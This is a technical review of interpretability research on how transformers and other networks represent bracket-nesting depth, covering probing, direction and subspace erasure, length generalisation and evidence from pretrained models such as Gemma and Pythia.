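Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied how attention patterns relate to behaviour in 270 small transformers. Each model had to classify strings with one bracket type as correct or incorrect. The training strings were either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could classify them all correctly without checking the order. The researchers tested which rule each model had learned with strings such as `)(`, which have equal numbers of each bracket but in the wrong order.

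In some models, an attention head distinguished the positions where more brackets had closed than opened. These models were more likely to reject the wrongly ordered strings, so attention patterns on familiar strings could help predict how a model would treat unfamiliar ones. Such heads never appeared in the first layer, and one-layer models never learned the nesting rule.

Li and colleagues then replaced all attention with uniform attention. Models whose heads consistently attended to the violations got worse at rejecting wrongly ordered strings, as one would expect if those heads helped enforce the nesting rule. But models with another kind of head, which attends to violations only if the string ends in one, got better, so those heads' attention pattern interfered with applying the rule even though it reflected the rule.

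On strings like those in training, the same replacement reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on average. Its effects on the two kinds of string were only weakly correlated (0.24). Part of the reason may be that with only one bracket type, no lookup is needed and uniform attention is enough to count. But attention that seems unnecessary on familiar strings can still matter a lot on unfamiliar ones.

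## Whether the model uses the depth that a probe reads

Three studies from 2026 removed depth from bracket models, with results that seem to conflict. Sharma and colleagues found no change in accuracy, while Nishit Singh found that removing a single direction made the model get almost every string wrong. Yuhang Jiang, in *Refit the Probe*, also found large losses, but showed that depth was still readable after the usual kind of removal. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what each model had to output and where in the network each study removed depth.

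### Removing a direction just before the output

Singh trained one-layer transformers of width 64 on Shuffle-k to output the set of brackets that may legally come next, and the models reached perfect validation accuracy. Singh then trained a linear classifier for the depth of each stack, as Tiwari and colleagues had done, and took the direction $w$ along which the classifier's scores vary most. On Shuffle-6, removing $w$ completely reduced whole-string accuracy to near zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

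Whole-string accuracy is a strict measure because one wrong set makes the whole string count as wrong. A model that is right at 90% of positions, with independent errors, gets only 1.5% of 40-token strings entirely right. Per-position accuracy fell much less.

The larger problem is that Singh removed the depth information from the final states and passed them straight to the decoder, the linear map that produces the output, without rerunning the rest of the transformer. The experiment therefore tests whether the decoder uses depth, but not whether attention or the feed-forward layer does.

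For the decoder, the result is close to guaranteed. The decoder treats `)` as legal when $v \cdot h + b$ is positive, where $h$ is the final state and $v$ is a fixed vector. The bracket is legal exactly when the counter for round brackets is above zero, so $v$ has to separate depth 0 from all other depths. A depth probe trained on the same states has to make the same distinction, so its vector $w$ probably points in a similar direction to $v$. Removing $v$ would make $v \cdot h$ zero after every prefix, and the decoder would always give the same answer. A random direction in 64 dimensions typically has a dot product of only about 1/8 with $v$, so removing it leaves the decoder's input nearly intact.

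Singh interprets the sharp collapse as a sign that the model has no backup encoding of depth. But the decoder's weights are fixed, so it could not have switched to a backup even if one existed. Looking for a backup requires training a new probe on the edited states, and Singh reports no such probe.

### Refitting the probe

Jiang made this check for every network in the main comparison. The networks have four layers and a width of 128. Jiang trained transformers, LSTMs, GRUs and two versions of Mamba, a newer design that carries a state of fixed size from token to token. The networks had to output the depth, from 0 to 10, after each token of a 40-token Dyck-2 string. All five architectures also learned parity and a task about permutations of three objects.

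In the refit check, one trains a probe, removes its direction from the activations, and trains a second probe from scratch on what is left. If the removal erased the depth, the second probe should fail. In the first layer of the Dyck transformers, both probes were 100% accurate. Across all tasks and architectures, the second probe's accuracy was within two percentage points of the first's in 58 of 60 networks. Depth was still readable after Jiang removed all ten independent directions that an eleven-way classifier can use.

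Yet removing one direction had reduced the Dyck transformers' accuracy by close to a third without removing the depth information.

A small example from *Refit the Probe* shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer writes a binary quantity y twice, so that

$$h = (y,\, y),$$

and the probe happens to use only the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate gives $(0, y)$. The old probe no longer works, but a new one reads y perfectly from the second coordinate. If the rest of the network reads the first coordinate, its accuracy collapses. If it reads the second, nothing changes. In both cases y is still there, so neither outcome shows whether the network could do without it.

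*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports the same problem with probes for truth in language models. After the probe's direction was removed, a new probe could still read the truth value from the remaining dimensions. The paper therefore draws no causal conclusion from the fact that the model's behaviour did not change.

Two of the bracket results show, without a second probe, that removing a probe's direction can leave the information it reads in the model's state. Jiang fine-tuned a pretrained Mamba model to output depth. The model lost less than 1% of its above-chance accuracy when the probe's direction was removed after the last layer. The output layer reads only that state, so the depth must still have been in it. Sharma and colleagues report a similar result in an appendix. They removed the direction of a probe for the type of bracket on top of the stack from the residual stream, and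 this had a much smaller effect than blocking attention. They conclude that the model uses the stack top in its attention pattern rather than in the residual stream. But the output layer reads only the final residual vector, and the model names the right bracket almost every time. The type must therefore be in that vector, and the small effect shows only that the removal left enough of it behind.

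### Erasing the whole subspace

Jiang used iterative nullspace projection, the usual method of subspace erasure, to remove more of the depth information, allowing it to erase up to 100 of the 128 dimensions. Jiang then deleted the same directions while the network ran.

Deleting many directions does damage whatever they contain, so each result needs a comparison with a random subspace of the same size. Jiang reports the loss as a share of the accuracy above chance:

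$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after removal}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{chance}}.$$

For the Dyck transformers, removing 32 directions gave a relative drop of 0.83, against 0.04 for 32 random ones. If chance is one in eleven and the original accuracy is 100%, these drops correspond to accuracies of about 25% and 96%. With the full budget, the drops were 0.93 and 0.59, so most of the damage no longer depended on which directions Jiang removed, and probes could still partly read the depth. The comparison at 32 directions is therefore more informative, although the erasure is far from complete at that point.

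A network trained to output depth has to use information about depth somewhere, so successfully erasing that information would almost certainly lower its accuracy. The large drop therefore mainly confirms that the erasure method works. It also shows that the small drops from erasing a single direction are misleading, but it doesn't show that a model trained on ordinary text or on bracket types relies on depth.

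The number of directions is also a poor measure of how widely the network spreads its depth code. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces an erasure method of the same name, proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same average activation. Erasing eleven depths therefore requires removing only the differences between their averages, which span at most ten dimensions. Iterative projection used up to 100 directions without completing the erasure.

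The example with two coordinates shows why. The averages for y = 0 and y = 1 are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Removing the single direction (1, 1) erases both copies at once, while a method that finds one coordinate at a time needs two steps. With 100 copies, it would need 100 steps instead of one. (An ordinary regularised probe would give two identical copies equal weight and find the diagonal immediately. Real copies differ in scale and noise, and a probe favours the cleaner ones.)

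Removing one direction from the activations is always enough to make a linear regression for depth fail, whatever shape the depths form. That direction is the covariance between the activations and depth. In the half circle of eleven depths from the discussion of the single-direction view, the vertical coordinate rises up to depth 5 and then falls, so it has no overall linear trend with depth. Once the horizontal coordinate is removed, every linear regression fails, but a classifier can still tell depth 5, at height 1, from depths 0 and 10, at height 0. A refit check for depth should therefore use a classifier, because a regression could miss most of what remains.

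Removing too much is a practical problem as well. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared erasure methods on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They erased the grammatical relations between words and measured word prediction, which was originally 94% accurate:

| Method | Projections | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after random removal |
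|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

Iterative projection caused a large drop in performance, but removing random directions caused a larger one, so the drop is no evidence that the model used grammatical relations. Mean projection, which removes differences between class averages, and LEACE both give clear results while removing far fewer directions. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the edited model the correct grammatical labels, to test whether performance fell because the labels were missing or because of other damage. Performance recovered more fully after mean projection and LEACE. These two methods and the restoration test would suit bracket models, where the true depth is always available.

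None of these methods guarantees that the information is gone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a nonlinear predictor may still recover a quantity when no linear predictor can. Feed-forward layers are nonlinear, so a model could in principle still use a depth that no linear probe can find. Jiang leaves open how to remove nonlinear codes.

### Fine-tuned Pythia and Mamba

Jiang repeated the experiments on two pretrained language models, Pythia (a transformer) and Mamba. Jiang gave each model new input embeddings and a new output layer, then fine-tuned it to output the depth of Dyck-2 strings. The table compares the layer where a probe read depth best with the layer where removing the probe's single direction did the most damage. Layer numbers start at 0, and damage is the relative drop, averaged over four runs.

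| Model | Layers | Most readable layer | Drop there | Most fragile layer | Drop there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 11 | 19% | 7 | 30% ± 19 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 22 | 4% | 9 | 21% ± 23 |
| Mamba-130M | 24 | 23 | 1% | 19 | 46% ± 20 |

Probes reached about 99% accuracy at the most readable layer of each model, but a cut several layers earlier did more harm than one at that layer. Perhaps the output layer can read the depth from many directions at once, while some computation in the middle of the network depends on fewer, but the results don't test this guess. The runs differed so much, especially for Pythia-410M, that the exact position of the most fragile layer is uncertain.

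Subspace erasure was harder in these wider models. After Jiang removed 256 of Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions, a new probe was still 42% accurate. The removal caused a relative drop of 0.92, but removing random subspaces also caused a drop of 0.42. For Mamba, a new probe was 49% accurate, and the relative drops were 0.71 for the erased subspace and 0.10 for random ones. Across the two models and two tasks, only 4 of 16 runs reduced the probe's accuracy to chance within the budget. Jiang therefore describes the erasure as partial and warns against treating the differences between the two architectures as real.

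Small choices in the procedure changed some results completely. On Dyck, probes were perfect at several layers of the four-layer Mamba networks, so the "best" layer depended on how the tie was broken. In two runs it was the third layer, where removing a direction reduced performance by 12% to 14%, and in the other two it was the last, where removing a direction had no effect on performance. An earlier analysis of the pretrained Mamba found no fragile layer because the probe and the ablation worked on different vectors. A Mamba block returns its new output separately from the running sum, and one has to add the two to get the full residual stream.

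Later layers may also rebuild depth after it is removed at one layer. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), removing a probe's direction for memorised text from one layer of a small Pythia model reduced the signal there from 0.64 to 0.16, but later layers partly rebuilt it. A bracket model could easily do the same if the bracket types remain in the residual stream, because a later head can count them again. A model whose performance drops only slightly after depth is removed at an early layer could therefore still need depth later. *LEACE* addresses this by erasing the target concept at every layer in turn, a procedure it calls concept scrubbing.

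### Why the three results differ

| | Singh | *Refit the Probe* | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Shuffle-k | Dyck-2, depth up to 10 | Dyck-(k,D), 20 to 40 types |
| Training target | set of legal next brackets | depth itself | next token |
| Main score | every set in the string correct | depth at each position | type of closing brackets with distant partners |
| What the scored output needs to express | whether each counter is above zero | exact depth | bracket type |
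| What was removed | top direction of a depth classifier | one direction, all ten, then up to 100 | directions from a depth regression |
| Where | final state, before the decoder | residual stream after a chosen layer | residual stream, apparently after the last layer |
| New probe after removal | none reported | yes | none reported |
| Effect of removing depth | near-total loss of whole strings | about a third for one direction, 83% for 32 | none |

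The training target explains much of the pattern. The correct output is a function of depth in Singh's and Jiang's experiments, whereas depth has little direct effect on the output in Sharma and colleagues' models. Altabaa and colleagues list the legal continuations of a bounded Dyck string, which depend on depth only at its limits. At depth zero, the string may end but no bracket may close; at the maximum depth, no bracket may open. In a language that allows ten levels, for example, the same stack top gives the same legal continuations at depths 3 and 4. Sharma and colleagues' main score leaves out even the limits.

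Jiang's comparison of transformers trained on bracket type with transformers trained on depth isolates the effect of the training target. Jiang probed both for the type of the bracket on top of the stack, at positions where a closing bracket had just exposed a bracket from at least eight tokens earlier. The test strings were balanced so that neither the number of each bracket so far nor the last four tokens revealed the type. In the transformers trained on type, probe accuracy rose from 53% after the first layer to 96% after the third and 100% after the fourth. In those trained on depth, it stayed close to chance. The training target alone can therefore determine whether a probe can read the contents of the stack from a small model.

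The attention patterns differ in the same way. In the first layer of Jiang's depth-trained transformers, all four heads spread their attention almost evenly over the prefix, with a slight preference for recent tokens, which resembles the averaging counter. In Sharma and colleagues' models, which have to identify a bracket, the second layer puts nearly all its attention on the stack top. The comparison is loose because it is between different layers, and the first layer of Sharma and colleagues' models also spreads its attention widely.

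Jiang also removed the direction of a probe for whatever each transformer had learned to output. At the most fragile layer, the relative drops averaged 0.72 and 0.95 for two versions of the type task, and 0.78 and 0.71 for two versions of the depth task. These large drops suggest that the training target determines which quantity is fragile, with no sign that depth is more fragile than type.

The effect of the training target has limits. When Jiang trained transformers to sort four bracket types into two groups, probes could still read the exact type with up to 59% accuracy, against 25% by chance, so training had not discarded all the information the task didn't need. The contrast between type-trained and depth-trained models did not appear in models with 1.4 billion parameters, so Jiang claims it only for the four-layer networks.

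The target, the late removal or some leftover depth could each explain the zero effect that Sharma and colleagues found, even if the model uses depth to find the right bracket. They did not use a new probe to check whether any depth was left.

In a more decisive experiment, researchers would take a model trained on bracket types and, just before the second layer's attention, erase the differences between the average activations for each depth. They would need to train a new classifier to confirm that depth was no longer readable. They could then measure whether the head still finds the stack top, how often the model closes with the right type, and whether it still respects the depth limit. Erasing random subspaces of the same size would show how much of the damage was specific to depth.

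### Consequences for the single-direction and distributed views

Singh's result supports the single-direction view less strongly than it first appears to, because a decoder that only has to separate zero from positive depth needs just one direction per counter, even if the model stores the full range of depths on a curve or across many dimensions.

In Jiang's refit results, depth survives the removal of ten directions or more. This shows that the removal was incomplete, but doesn't by itself show that the model stores depth in several places. The two-coordinate example stores y along a single direction, since every activation $(y, y)$ lies on the line through the origin and (1, 1), yet a second probe still succeeds. The first probe found a direction at an angle to that line, so removing it shortened the activations but left them proportional to y. The same can happen in 128 dimensions when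 a probe tilts away from the depth direction to avoid noise from other features.

It is just as hard to infer a distributed code from the number of steps that iterative projection takes. In one run, Jiang found that reading depth on Dyck took more principal components than reading parity, especially in early Mamba layers. This is some evidence for a broader code, but principal components capture the largest variation in the activations, which need not come from depth.

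The averages for each depth allow a more direct test. If depth lies along one direction, the differences between these averages are parallel, and removing that direction stops every linear classifier from reading depth. If a classifier still works after the removal, the averages span more dimensions, as they would on a curve or with a separate direction for each depth. Either test could miss a code that packs the whole stack nonlinearly, because the average for each depth mixes all the different stacks of that size.

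## Whether trained transformers handle longer and deeper strings

If a transformer has learned to count brackets, its count should still be right on strings longer than any in its training data. Researchers call this length generalisation, and testing for it is a way to check a model's method without looking at its activations.

Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on correctly nested strings to output, after every token, the full set of tokens that may come next. A model gets a string right only if every set is correct, and it solves a given length if it gets at least 90% of the strings of that length right. They measure length in bracket pairs, so a string of 256 pairs has 512 brackets and requires 513 sets. If errors are independent, a model solves that length only if it makes at most about one mistake in 4,900 positions.

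### Strings as long as those in training

Altabaa and colleagues trained and tested a four-layer transformer separately at each length from 8 to 256 bracket pairs, with up to 65,536 training strings and five runs per setting. The model used rotary positional encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. With nesting at most four levels deep, it solved both Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 at every length. Without a depth limit, it solved them only up to 64 pairs.

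With a depth limit, a model can often work out the current depth from recent tokens alone. If the depth changes by four levels within a stretch of a Dyck-(k,4) string, that stretch must run between depth 0 and depth 4, so its tokens are enough to determine the exact depth. A long random string reaches each of these two depths about once every 12 tokens, so a few dozen recent tokens are often enough. Without a limit, the same stretch could occur at any depth, and the model has to use the whole prefix.

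The models that failed on unbounded Dyck-1 at 128 pairs or more still got 20% to 33% of the strings entirely right, but they could have done this without counting. About a quarter of random balanced strings of that length return to depth zero only at the end. A model gets all of these strings right if it treats both brackets as legal at every position between the first and the last.

### Longer strings

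For the length tests, Altabaa and colleagues trained on strings of 8 to 32 pairs and tested on strings of up to 256. They tried 27 architectures, combining three model sizes with nine ways of handling position, including no positional encoding. Five runs of each gave 135 models per language. To succeed, a single model had to pass at every length.

| Language | Trained and tested at the same length | Trained up to 32 pairs, tested up to 256 |
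|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1, depth at most 4 | solved at every length | no model succeeded |
| Dyck-2, depth at most 4 | solved at every length | no model succeeded |
| Dyck-1, unbounded | solved up to 64 pairs | 1 of 135 models succeeded |
| Dyck-2, unbounded | solved up to 64 pairs | no model succeeded |

The successful model had four layers, no positional encoding and an extra start token. It was trained on strings of at most 32 pairs, yet it did better on 256-pair strings than the rotary models trained on strings of that length. It also handled deeper nesting, since random strings with no depth limit typically reach a maximum depth of about 9 at 32 pairs and about 27 at 256.

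One success in 135 shows that training can produce a solution that works at these lengths, but not that it usually does. The other four runs of the same architecture failed. So did every model with neither the extra token nor positional encoding, even though the strings already began with a start marker. The extra token may therefore have made no difference.

Surprisingly, transformers generalised worse on the bounded languages than on unbounded Dyck-1. Longer strings with a depth limit of four contain no new depths or stacks, so only their length can have caused the failures. Part of the reason may be the number of hard decisions. In unbounded Dyck-1, the legal next tokens depend only on whether the depth is zero, and a random balanced string returns to zero only about three times on average, however long it is. With a limit of four, about one position in 12 is at depth zero and another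 one in 12 is at the limit, so the legal next tokens differ from the usual set at about 85 positions in a 256-pair string. The model also has to distinguish depth 4 from depth 3, which it can't do from the sign of an averaged count alone.

### Why a counting program carries over

The successful architecture suits the C-RASP program for Dyck-1, which needs no positional encodings and works at every length. Altabaa and colleagues point out the connection, but their evidence is the model's accuracy, which doesn't establish that the model counts this way.

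Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* why training might favour such programs. They imagine an ideal learner that, for each maximum length n, considers the transformers that are right on all strings up to length n/2 and chooses one that is close to the simplest. Simple transformers have few layers and heads, low precision and small weights, and positional information has little effect on which distant tokens they attend to.

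If a C-RASP program solves the task, the learner never needs to exceed a fixed level of complexity, which limits it to finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm fails on some string, so once the training strings are long enough to include a failure for each one, every transformer the learner chooses is correct up to its full length n. Since the program for Dyck-1 does not refer to positions, the guarantee also covers transformers without positional encodings.

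Unbounded Dyck-2 has no such program, because a fixed number of counts cannot record the order of the open brackets. The ideal learner would have to choose increasingly complex transformers as the strings got longer.

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on 17 regular languages, with training strings of up to 50 tokens and test strings of up to 150. Transformers generalised on the 13 languages for which the researchers had found a program and failed on those that have none. For example, they failed on the language of strings over a, b and e in which the last symbol other than e is b. To recognise it, a model has to find the most recent a or b, much as a model that matches brackets has to find the last open bracket.

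But some lookups generalise. In one of Altabaa and colleagues' tasks, the model had to find the previous occurrence of the current symbol and copy the symbol after it. No C-RASP program can do this, yet 5 of the 27 architectures solved it at up to eight times the longest training length. Relative positional encodings, which represent the distance between two tokens, worked for this task, whereas unbounded Dyck-1 needed no positional encoding. A Dyck-2 model has to both count and look up, which may be why none of the nine options was enough.

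The theory also leaves open how long the training strings must be. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length for every C-RASP program. For two restricted versions of C-RASP, they prove that the number of training strings needed grows at most exponentially with the size of the program.

This may explain why transformers fail to generalise on parity even when the number of 1s is capped at 50, although any fixed cap makes parity expressible in C-RASP. The program has to list every allowed even number, so it grows with the cap. A program that checks for more than 50 ones only has to store the number 50, and transformers generalise almost perfectly on that task. However, the bound is only an upper limit on the data needed, and neither restricted version contains Dyck-1, which requires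 comparing two counts at every position.

### Why predictions of failure were more accurate

Altabaa and colleagues compared their results with the predictions of seven theories. Four are based, respectively, on star-free languages, AC0, TC0 and C-RASP. The fifth, MPC, treats positions as computers that exchange messages. The sixth, BAPO, limits how much information later tokens can get from earlier ones. The seventh, based on how often changing one input bit changes the answer, doesn't apply to Dyck languages.

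The other six predict that transformers can handle bounded Dyck-1 and Dyck-2. Only TC0, C-RASP and MPC predict success on unbounded Dyck-1, and only TC0 and MPC predict it on unbounded Dyck-2.

Across all 16 tasks in the length tests, 33 of the theories' 68 predictions of success were right, as were 27 of their 34 predictions of failure. C-RASP did best, with 13 correct predictions out of 16.

Predictions of success are weaker because they rest either on a hand-designed transformer, which training may never find, or on an upper bound such as TC0, which only means that nobody has ruled the task out. Predictions of failure can also be right for the wrong reason. Several theories predict failure on parity because no suitable transformer exists under their assumptions. But Altabaa and colleagues trained models on 65,536 strings of only eight bits, and the models got 50% to 59% of a sample of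 those strings right. A transformer can easily represent parity at that length, so the failure must come from training.

### Positional encodings

Yao and colleagues had already found in 2021 that length generalisation on brackets depends on the positional encoding. They trained transformers on Dyck-(8,10) strings of up to 700 tokens and tested them on strings of 701 to 1,400. They compared three encodings:

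- a learned vector for each position
- sines and cosines of the position
- the single number i/6000 for position i

With two or more layers, all three gave near-perfect accuracy at the training lengths. On the longer strings, only the single number did.

A learned encoding has no trained vectors for positions after 700, and sines and cosines produce combinations there that did not occur in training. The single number continues slightly further along the same scale. Yao and colleagues also gave the single number its own coordinate but added the other encodings to the token vectors, so the separate coordinate may explain part of the difference.

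With the same encoding, two-layer transformers reached over 94% accuracy on longer strings in all 16 bracket languages Yao and colleagues tried, with up to 128 bracket types and depths up to 15. This doesn't contradict the later failures on bounded Dyck, because Yao and colleagues' tests were much easier. Their longest test strings were twice as long as the longest training strings, compared with eight times in the later tests, and they scored the share of closing brackets the model predicted correctly. A model that gets each closing bracket right 94% of the time, with independent errors, would almost never get all 500 right in a 1,000-token string. Altabaa and colleagues also didn't include this encoding among their nine options.

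The encoding that helped with brackets did worse than learned vectors on ordinary text. When Yao and colleagues trained a language model on Wikipedia articles, its validation loss was 1.55 with the single-number encoding and 1.31 with learned vectors.

### Looping, padding and built-in stacks

Giving the transformer more computation might also improve length generalisation. Jerad and colleagues trained transformers without positional encodings to accept or reject strings. They used a million training strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. The ordinary model had six layers. The looped version repeated the middle two layers about log N times for a string of length N, and the padded version also added blank symbols in proportion to N. The table shows the best accuracy from five runs.

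| Language | Ordinary | Looped | Looped and padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 85% | 86% | 86% |
| Dyck-2 | 83% | 84% | 87% |
| Boolean formulas, operators last | 67% | 75% | 75% |

The test set had 2,000 strings, so a difference of one point could easily be chance. The four-point gain on Dyck-2 is more likely to be real, but it comes from the best of five runs, which is little evidence of how a typical run would perform. The largest gain was on Boolean formulas written with each operator after its operands, a task that probably requires more layers for longer inputs. Extra computation hardly helped on Dyck-1, which requires only a simple count that the ordinary model can already express.

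A more direct change is to build a stack into the attention layer, as Brian DuSell and David Chiang did in 2023 with stack attention. In its simpler version, the layer computes three weights at each token, for pushing, popping and leaving the stack unchanged. The new stack is the weighted average of the three outcomes, so training can adjust the weights gradually. DuSell and Chiang found that transformers with stack attention learned context-free languages that ordinary transformers struggle with. But each stack depends on the previous one, so the layer has to process tokens in order and loses much of the speed of ordinary attention. Slightly wrong weights also blur the stack, and the blurring can build up over a long string.

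### Separating the causes of failure

Yao and colleagues' two-layer construction handles bounded Dyck languages at any fixed maximum length, so limited expressivity does not explain trained transformers' failures on them. It is less clear whether limited expressivity explains the failures on unbounded Dyck-2, because the known construction needs more precision on long strings than ordinary hardware has.

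If a solution is known to exist, a failure at the training lengths points to a problem with training. For example, the rotary model failed on unbounded Dyck-1 beyond 64 pairs. It could have implemented the counter, because setting all queries and keys to zero makes attention uniform whatever the rotation, but it did not learn to do so in training.

Altabaa and colleagues show how much the training signal can matter. They trained models to check whether a list of a graph's edges contains a particular edge. Models trained only on the final answer failed. When the researchers put the question before the list and labelled every edge as a match or not, the same architecture solved the task at every size but one.

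If a model works at the training lengths but fails on longer strings, the positional encoding is a plausible cause, and changing it tests this. Changing the encoding restored accuracy in Yao and colleagues' experiments. For bounded Dyck, none of the nine encoding options in Altabaa and colleagues' experiments did, so the failure could also occur because the model learned a solution that depends on length in some other way.

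### What a failure implies about the learned code

A model can fail on longer strings even though its activations still contain the correct count. Suppose one head outputs depth divided by position, and a later layer has learned to treat any value above 0.01 as a positive depth. This works on strings of up to 66 tokens, where a depth of 1 always gives at least 0.015. At position 500, a depth of 5 gives exactly 0.01, so the later layer treats every depth from 1 to 5 as zero.

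Other ways of encoding depth would fail differently. A model that has learned a separate vector for each depth has none for depths it has never seen, but it could still handle long strings with familiar depths. If a model uses depth to look up the matching bracket, it could compute the depth correctly and still pick an older bracket at the same depth, because the attention scores of successive candidates differ less in longer strings.

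Researchers can separate the effects of length and depth by varying them independently. A string of 32 opening brackets followed by their 32 closing brackets reaches depth 32 in only 64 tokens, while a string of repeated `()` pairs can be any length without going deeper than 1. Random unbounded strings get longer and deeper together, so a low score on them could be due to either change.

A model's success also may not show how it encodes depth. The model that handled Dyck-1 up to 256 pairs only had to distinguish zero depth from positive depth, which it could do whether it encoded depth along a line or a curve.

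## Whether the same structure appears in pretrained language models

Most of the bracket experiments used models that had little to learn except nesting. A language model trained on web pages and code learns nesting along with many other things, sees few deeply nested passages, and can often predict a closing bracket from a familiar phrase. Some pretrained models represent the number of characters in a line as a position along a curve, so it's natural to look for a similar representation of bracket depth.

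### Bracket depth in Gemma and Qwen

In July 2026, Bassi and Tomar published such a search in three open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. They used the models as released, without fine-tuning them on the task as *Refit the Probe* did with Pythia. They looked for several ordered quantities in the residual stream:

- bracket depth from 0 to 10, half in synthetic strings and half in real code
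- the indentation level of Python code
- the row and column of a cell in a text table
- the order of magnitude of a number

For each quantity, they trained linear probes on 4,000 token positions and tested them on 1,000 others. They also averaged the activations for each value of the quantity and counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance between the averages. To see whether attention heads rearrange these averages, they compared the distances between the averages before and after applying each head's query matrix. Their twist score is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of distances, so a head that preserves all relative distances scores 0.

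| Quantity | Best probe score on held-out tokens | Components needed | Highest twist score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 53–57% | 1 | 0.03–0.13 |
| Table column | 98–99.6% | 1 | not reported |
| Table row | 75–82% | 1–4 | 0.14–0.24 |
| Indentation | 94–95% | 2–3 | 0.21–0.80 |
| Order of magnitude | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 | 0.21–0.72 |

For the two Gemma models, they also examined the 20 sparse autoencoder features that varied most with depth. They called a feature selective if its activation at its best depth was more than three times its average. At the best layer, 15 of the 20 features were selective in Gemma-2-2B and 9 in Gemma-2-9B.

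Bassi and Tomar conclude that bracket depth lies on a one-dimensional manifold, as character counts do in Claude. They argue that the embeddings already contain this manifold, because a token's identity determines its depth, and that attention heads only need to read it.

A token's identity can't determine its depth, however. In `(((`, the same token occurs at depths 1, 2 and 3. These models don't add positional vectors to their embeddings, so all three brackets have identical activations until the first attention layer. Token identity can only correlate with depth. For example, a token made of several closing brackets is more likely to follow deep nesting. The synthetic strings also close every bracket with `)`, whatever its type, so the synthetic half of the data can't show whether a model matches bracket types.

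The probe results are also weak evidence for an orderly code. The probes got at least 99% of the training positions right, but only 53% to 57% of the held-out ones. Bassi and Tomar attribute this gap to shortcuts based on token identity. The high training accuracy means little, since the activations have over 2,000 coordinates and a linear classifier with that many can fit almost any labels for 4,000 positions. Bassi and Tomar compare the held-out accuracy with 9%, the accuracy expected from guessing uniformly among eleven depths. Always guessing the most common depth would do better than 9% if shallow depths are more common, but they don't report this baseline.

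### One outlier could explain the line

In Gemma-2-2B, the average activation for depth 0 has its own direction at layer 8, while the averages for depths 2 to 10 have nearly the same direction. A single outlier like this can make one component dominate even if the other depths are in no order at all. Let Δ be the distance from the average for depth 0 to the mean of the other ten averages, and let s be the typical (root-mean-square) distance of those ten from their own mean. The first component then explains at least this share of the variance:

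$$\frac{\tfrac{10}{11}\Delta^2}{\tfrac{10}{11}\Delta^2 + 10s^2}.$$

If Δ is ten times s, the share is 90%, however the other ten averages are arranged.

The low twist scores could have the same cause. Eleven depths form 55 pairs, and the ten pairs that include depth 0 would have much larger distances than the rest. Suppose Δ is again ten times s and the other ten depths are evenly spaced along a short line. A head that shuffled those ten at random but kept depth 0 far away would still have a twist score of only about 0.04. The highest scores in the two Gemma models were 0.03 and 0.06.

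The selective features don't settle the question either. A feature active only at depth 0 counts as selective, and the three features that Bassi and Tomar plot respond to depth 0, increasing depth and the maximum depth, respectively. The depth-0 feature also mostly detects the value zero in other tasks, and Bassi and Tomar describe such features as marking the beginning of a structure. Features for intermediate depths would be better evidence of a continuous scale. Bassi and Tomar mention some but don't show how sharply these features are tuned.

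These results are good evidence that Gemma-2-2B distinguishes text outside brackets from text inside them. To test whether it also represents depth on a scale, one could repeat the analysis without depth 0 and compare only tokens of the same kind, such as single opening parentheses.

Bassi and Tomar also tested the three main directions by replacing a token's coordinates along them with those of a token at a different depth. Probe accuracy in Gemma-2-2B fell from 50% to 15%, while replacing the coordinates along three random directions changed almost nothing. But this only tests whether the probe uses the main directions, which is likely because they best separate the average activations for each depth. Bassi and Tomar did not measure the model's own predictions, and they say the experiment doesn't establish whether the model uses the directions.

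The evidence for indentation is better. The probes worked well on new tokens, and the Qwen heads that changed the distances most still kept the levels in order. Indentation shows the nesting depth of Python's blocks, but a model can get that depth from the spaces at the start of the current line, without adding up openings and closings across the whole text. This is similar to counting characters from the last line break.

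### Closing several parentheses at once

If there is only one bracket type, a model that closes brackets one at a time could manage by distinguishing only depth 0 from all other depths. Tokenization makes the task harder for many language models. They have separate tokens for `)`, `))`, `)))` and `))))`, so they often have to predict the exact number of closing parentheses in one step.

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on this choice in *Failure by Interference*. Each prompt had a comment asking for a number to be printed, followed by unfinished code such as `print(str(str(454`, which needs three closing parentheses. The table shows how often the models chose the right token.

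| Model | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

GPT-2 XL did worse than the smaller GPT-2 models on three parentheses, so size alone doesn't explain the errors.

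Rai and colleagues measured how much each attention head and feed-forward neuron directly raises the score of each of the four closing tokens. The output layer adds these contributions to produce the final scores. Most components were unreliable. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 favoured the correct token at least 70% of the time for just one of the four tokens, six did so for two, and only one did so for all four. That head was right almost every time, while the full model averaged 96%.

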